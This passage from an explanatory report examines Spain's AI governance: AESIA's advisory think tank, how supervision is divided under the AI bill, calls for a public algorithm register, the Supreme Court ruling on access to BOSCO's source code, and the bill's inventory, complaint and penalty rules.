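The Laboratorio de Ideas, an advisory think tank that AESIA launched in April 2026, is the closest thing to the participation campaigners wanted. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026) lists four themes for the think tank's first year: the image and dignity of women, disinformation, children, and work.

La Moncloa lists 24 members. Eight come from universities and research, six from a "public sector" group that includes the AEPD's president, and four from business associations and similar bodies. The remaining six are "social agents". Two represent the trade unions CCOO and UGT, and two are policy researchers. The other two lead the consumer federation CECU and the Asociación de Internautas, an internet users' association. Both work on digital rights.

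Rights organisations are therefore barely represented. CECU also appears to have signed the 2022 letter, under the name Confederación de Consumidores y Usuarios. But nobody on the list represents any of the seven groups that drafted the letter, or an organisation working mainly on racism, migration or policing. The four themes also leave out policing, migration and welfare benefits, where a faulty algorithm can do people the most harm.

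The Laboratorio has consulted more widely than its membership suggests. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026) describes meetings in several cities where women's associations, school students, businesses and older people made proposals. The Laboratorio also brings in lawyers, economists and political scientists, which partly answers Membrives's question about social expertise. But its members are outside advisers whose role does not include inspecting systems. No later statement by Membrives about the agency has been found, so her view of the Laboratorio is unknown.

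### How the AI bill would divide supervision

Under the AI bill, AESIA would share supervision with other authorities. Those that already regulate products such as toys, vehicles and medical devices would also supervise the AI in them. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), most other uses, such as those in employment and education, would fall mainly to AESIA. The AEPD and the General Council of the Judiciary would supervise AI in particular fields, including the biometric and crime-prediction systems already described. AESIA would be the single point of contact.

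EU law explains part of this division. The AI Act requires high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice to be supervised by a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. AESIA would struggle to meet them because its president is a secretary of state. People identified by police cameras would therefore have a supervisor with stronger guarantees of independence than people rejected for a job by a program. Benefit claimants would probably also have to rely on AESIA, although the body using the program against them might be part of the government.

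Some cases would fall to more than one authority. Jove Villares (2025) examines where supervisors were likely to overlap and need to coordinate under an earlier draft of the bill. If a company used software to rank job applicants from video interviews, AESIA could examine the software and the AEPD could examine the use of personal data. The labour inspectorate, whose powers AESIA's statute leaves intact, could examine the hiring. Three authorities might find more problems than one would, but a rejected applicant could spend months finding out which one to ask.

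AESIA's power to punish companies is also in doubt. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says that AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. But according to the ministry's account of the bill, Spanish authorities can't punish anybody until a law defines the offences, penalties and procedure. The bill meant to supply those rules for the AI Act is still before Congress, so by the ministry's reasoning AESIA can't yet impose the fines.

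## How can people find out about and challenge the algorithms that Spanish authorities use?

People need to know that a program exists before they can contest a decision it helped to make. In March 2025, Spain had no national list of the algorithms its authorities used, according to the IA Ciudadana proposal that La Marea published.

The best-known systems do very different jobs. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to rate risks such as reoffending, based on a prisoner's record, behaviour and circumstances. These ratings can influence decisions on leave and parole. In gender-violence cases, police officers answer a questionnaire about the victim and the aggressor, and VioGén produces a risk level that guides how closely they protect the victim. Some men have killed women whom VioGén had rated as low risk. Until 2024, the National Police used VeriPol to analyse the wording of robbery reports and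 estimate whether they were false. BOSCO checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills.

BOSCO is the simplest of the four. It applies fixed rules that people wrote, so a register limited to AI could leave it out. But it has denied the discount to people entitled to it, and a campaign group spent seven years trying to see its code.

### The proposal for a register

Some time after May 2023, civil society put the demand for a register to the government through Spain's open-government process, in which public bodies and outside groups discuss commitments on transparency. The proposed register would cover rule-based algorithms and risk-prediction systems as well as generative AI. Public bodies would publish technical information on each system's design and operation, along with the test cases they had used to check that it worked correctly. They would also publish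 the source code or provide it on request. For systems that learn from data, they would provide information about the training process and the data.

Under the proposal, the government would also coordinate the transparency units that handle information requests, so that they accept requests about software. Its author had asked about more than a dozen automated systems and met a different objection almost every time. Officials cited intellectual property, national security, the secrecy of inspections or the confidentiality of decisions, or argued that a system was purely internal. Each refusal meant a complaint to the Transparency Council, which reviews such refusals, and then possibly a court case.

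That author is almost certainly Civio, because the text refers to "our position" in the lawsuit over source code and mentions IA Ciudadana separately, as a group that had met the government. The proposal therefore appears to come from one organisation with close ties to the coalition, and nothing in it connects the wording to Membrives.

IA Ciudadana made its own case for a compulsory national register in March 2025, in an article that Civio published first. The coalition argued that the EU database of high-risk systems would be too narrow because it would omit rule-based programs such as BOSCO, cover only new systems, and keep police, border and migration systems in a section closed to the public.

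The coalition wanted Spain to register every algorithm that makes decisions in public administration and in sectors such as health, education and welfare, including those already in use and those in policing and border control. It asked for explanations that ordinary people could follow and channels for reporting problems. It also wanted the register to keep entries for systems that authorities had abandoned, which would presumably include VeriPol, and to give the reasons so that others would not repeat the mistake.

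Experience abroad supports making registration compulsory, since voluntary registers tended to list the fewest algorithms. IA Ciudadana counted 34 active registers in Europe, but only the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Norway and France had comprehensive national ones. The Dutch register listed more than 600 algorithms. Within Spain, a Valencian law requires publication of automated systems, and Catalonia has published detailed descriptions of several algorithms, including their training, bias checks and human review.

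Authorities can reasonably withhold some details of a fraud detector. If the police had released the words VeriPol treated as signs of a false report, somebody inventing a robbery could have avoided them. But that risk is a poor reason to conceal that the system exists, what officials use it for or how often it is wrong.

### BOSCO in the courts

BOSCO belongs to the ministry for ecological transition, and electricity companies use it to check applications. It uses tax and social security records and facts such as family circumstances, disability and whether the applicant is a victim of gender violence. The result determines whether the applicant counts as a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer, as the *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains. If the databases lack the necessary information, the program reports that it can't make the calculation, and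 the applicant has to supply documents.

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that decided the case, describes the case's history. On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document that would explain how it worked. The ministry didn't reply, which counted as a refusal under Spanish law, and Civio complained to the Transparency Council that November.

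The ministry argued that source code was not "public information" because a program is neither content nor a document. It said disclosure would endanger national security, public security and personal data, and would harm the state's intellectual property by letting others copy the program. It also said it could not release only part of the material.

In February 2019, the Council granted most of Civio's request. It found that the ministry had barely argued the security point and that a specification contains no personal data. But it accepted the intellectual property argument for withholding the source code, because international treaties protect software in the same way as literary works. The ministry handed over a functional analysis describing what the program did and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

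Civio sued for the code, but a central administrative court ruled against it in December 2021. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, rejected its appeal in April 2024 and ordered it to pay costs. Both courts considered BOSCO a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure. They reasoned that a public body made the decision and that anyone who disagreed could appeal against it. The first court added that the two documents already showed how the program worked.

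This reasoning is incomplete because a program can differ from its description. Suppose a specification correctly grants a discount to pensioners on low incomes, but a programmer leaves widows' pensions off the software's list of recognised pensions. All the test cases involve retirement pensions, so the program passes every test. It then refuses every widow who applies. Each widow can appeal, but she sees only her own refusal and may assume she misunderstood the rules. Someone who read the code could find the omission and correct it for everyone.

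BOSCO had made errors of this kind. Civio told the Supreme Court that the program had denied the discount to widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. The state could answer that these errors had come to light without the code, but Civio argued that only the code would show whether there were more.

The security argument was more serious. The state's expert, who headed the technical unit that ran BOSCO, warned that an attacker could study the code to find a "zero-day" flaw, which the software's developers don't yet know about and so can't fix. The attacker might then reach data on people's incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence, or break into connected databases, and the ministry would struggle to notice. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre agreed that disclosure makes vulnerabilities more severe.

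Publishing code lets others find and report flaws, though it also gives attackers something to study. The government was inconsistent about doing so. The state secretariat for digitalisation had published the code of Radar COVID, its pandemic contact-tracing app, while other departments maintained that releasing code was too dangerous.

Before the Supreme Court, Civio argued against the intellectual property claim. It said that copyright protects almost everything a public body writes, so if copyright alone could justify secrecy, little would remain of the right to information. Civio also argued that BOSCO's code translates the law into computer language and in practice becomes the rule that each applicant faces. Since Spanish copyright doesn't cover legal texts, Civio said it shouldn't cover the code either. As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision.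 Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls intellectual property an "excuse".

The Transparency Council, which had been defending its 2019 decision, withdrew from the case. The Supreme Court heard the remaining parties in July 2025 and ruled for Civio on 11 September, almost exactly seven years after the original request. Wisner Glusko explains in *The Impact of the Bosco Case* that the state must give the foundation access to the source code.

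According to OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the court held that the state can't use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies. It weighed the competing interests instead of treating the legal limits on access as absolute, so the security risk was not enough to keep BOSCO's code secret.

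The ruling gives future applicants a much stronger argument, but a public body can still say that the balance is different for another program, especially in policing. The ruling also does little to help people who don't know which program to ask about.

### From first draft to Congress

The government approved a first draft of the AI bill in March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure, ESMARTCITY (2025) reported. The government still took more than 14 months to produce the final version. During that time, citizens, companies, civil-society organisations, judges and academics commented on the draft in a public hearing.

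The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026. On 8 June, the governing board of the Congress of Deputies sent it to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, with amendments due by 30 June. That referral is the latest step recorded in the dossier Congress published in August.

The part most relevant to campaigners is a chapter on AI in the state's own administration, which EU law didn't require. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital says it added these measures in response to numerous proposals from the public hearing, but it doesn't say who made them. The measures therefore can't be credited to Membrives, Lafede.cat, Algorights or IA Ciudadana, although the coalition had called for a register that same March.

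### An inventory with many exemptions

Article 12 of the bill would create an inventory of AI systems that state bodies use in electronic administrative procedures. Unlike the EU database, it would cover systems of every risk level, but it would otherwise fall well short of the register that campaigners requested.

| What campaigners asked for | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| All public administrations | State bodies only, leaving out regional governments and city councils |
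| Rule-based programs as well as AI | AI systems, as the AI Act defines them |
| Policing and border systems included | Exemptions for defence and national security, and for systems whose publication might conflict with limits in the transparency law |
| Design, test cases and access to source code | At least the provider, the body using the system, any other companies involved in selling it, and the system's category |

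These limits would affect the best-known systems. RisCanvi belongs to the Catalan government, so the inventory would not include it. VioGén belongs to the state, but the interior ministry could seek an exemption on public-security grounds. BOSCO might not count as AI, though the bill refers at one point to "each algorithm or AI system", which leaves a little room for a broader reading. The hypothetical city that uses a program to choose which benefit claims to inspect would be exempt because it is a city.

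The Congreso de los Diputados text also exempts from the inventory systems that detect fraud or protect the integrity of the benefits system. Another exemption covers systems whose publication could increase the risk of an attack, if the body can demonstrate that risk. This resembles the security argument that failed in the BOSCO case. A third applies when publication might conflict with Article 14 of the transparency law, which the ministry used against Civio. The Supreme Court required a weighing of interests under that article, but the exemption doesn't mention one. A body could therefore leave a program out of the inventory without anyone knowing to request its code.

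The bill would give even stronger protection to systems that detect tax fraud. The inventory could include them only without any information that would let people understand, infer or reproduce how they work, or evade them. The bill would also amend the general tax law to reinforce their secrecy. There is a good case for hiding the criteria used to select taxpayers for inspection, but the ban covers information that would let people "know" the systems, which could also rule out basic facts about their accuracy.

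A later government decree would specify the inventory's format, its full contents and who maintains it. In its legal report on an earlier draft of the bill, the AEPD (2026) asked the government to name the body that would compile the inventory, but the bill still leaves that choice to the decree. The AEPD also suggested that the inventory include the information that providers must submit to the EU database.

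Each state body would also appoint an AI delegate. According to La Moncloa, the delegate would promote new AI projects, train staff, advise on purchases and help to assess discrimination and effects on fundamental rights. The same person would thus encourage a state body to adopt AI and help check whether its AI was harmful. The AEPD wanted the law to define the delegate's functions, training and independence in more detail.

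### Complaints

Article 9 would let any person or organisation with reason to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act complain to the supervisor responsible. A group such as Lafede.cat or Civio could therefore complain about a system without first finding a victim willing to come forward. AESIA would run a single entry point and forward complaints to the right authority within ten working days, which would help with the overlap between supervisors.

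The supervisor could inspect the system, demand corrections, open a penalty case, or close the complaint and give reasons. The person who complained would not become a party to any penalty case. If a state office refused a woman a benefit because of a faulty score, her complaint could help get the system corrected, but she might still not receive the benefit. To get it, she would have to appeal the refusal itself, first through the office and then through the courts.

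The AEPD objected to the complaint procedure in the earlier draft, under which the supervisor would have three months to decide whether to accept a complaint and its silence would count as a rejection. The AEPD pointed out that authorities have a duty to answer people, and warned that the rule might violate the right to effective judicial protection.

The government removed the rule, but Article 9 sets no new deadline for a decision. In one respect this is worse for the person complaining, because it is now less clear when she could act. The old draft treated silence as a refusal after three months, which she could then appeal.

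### Penalties and public bodies

Under the bill, the maximum fine is the fixed amount already described or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That share is 7% for prohibited practices, 1% for serious infringements and 0.5% for minor ones. For other very serious infringements, such as a provider's failure to report a serious incident, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. Small and medium-sized companies can benefit from the lower of the two limits.

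The government's slides give the maximum fine for high-risk systems as €15 million or 3% of turnover. This overstates what most offenders would face, because the bill classes most breaches of the high-risk rules as merely "serious". Under the bill, a company with a turnover of €2 billion that failed to register a high-risk system would risk a fine of up to €20 million, compared with €60 million under the maximum in the slides.

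A public body that committed the same infringement would not be fined, because the exclusion that protects the police covers the whole public sector, including regional institutions. An order to correct the effects could help someone whom a program has wrongly refused a benefit more than a fine would. But the supervisor would have to be willing to issue that order, and for most benefit systems the supervisor would be AESIA, which answers to the government.

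Without fines, disciplinary action is the main personal risk for officials. The AEPD wanted the law to list the infringements that would count as disciplinary offences. The draft it reviewed referred only to the general rules on discipline, and the bill's preamble still does. The AEPD also noted that the draft did not make it a serious or very serious infringement to use a system for a purpose its provider had not intended. An office might do this if it bought a program to sort applications and then used it to decide them.

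The AEPD's most practical objection was to the government's claim that the law would have no budgetary impact. The government had based this claim partly on the fact that other supervisors could get technical help from AESIA. The AEPD replied that such help didn't cover work like handling complaints and inspecting systems, and that relying on AESIA would compromise its own independence. It had estimated that its duties under the first draft would require about €3 million and a new department with 31 posts and seven support staff. It put the cost of the extra duties in the later draft at another €450,000.

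The government accepted part of the criticism about independence. Under the bill, AESIA can help another supervisor use its public powers only if this doesn't affect that supervisor's independence. Decisions of the joint committee of supervisors also don't bind independent authorities. The bill makes the judges' governing council responsible for supervising policing systems, as the AEPD had suggested, which should reduce the AEPD's workload. The preamble doesn't mention extra money for either authority.
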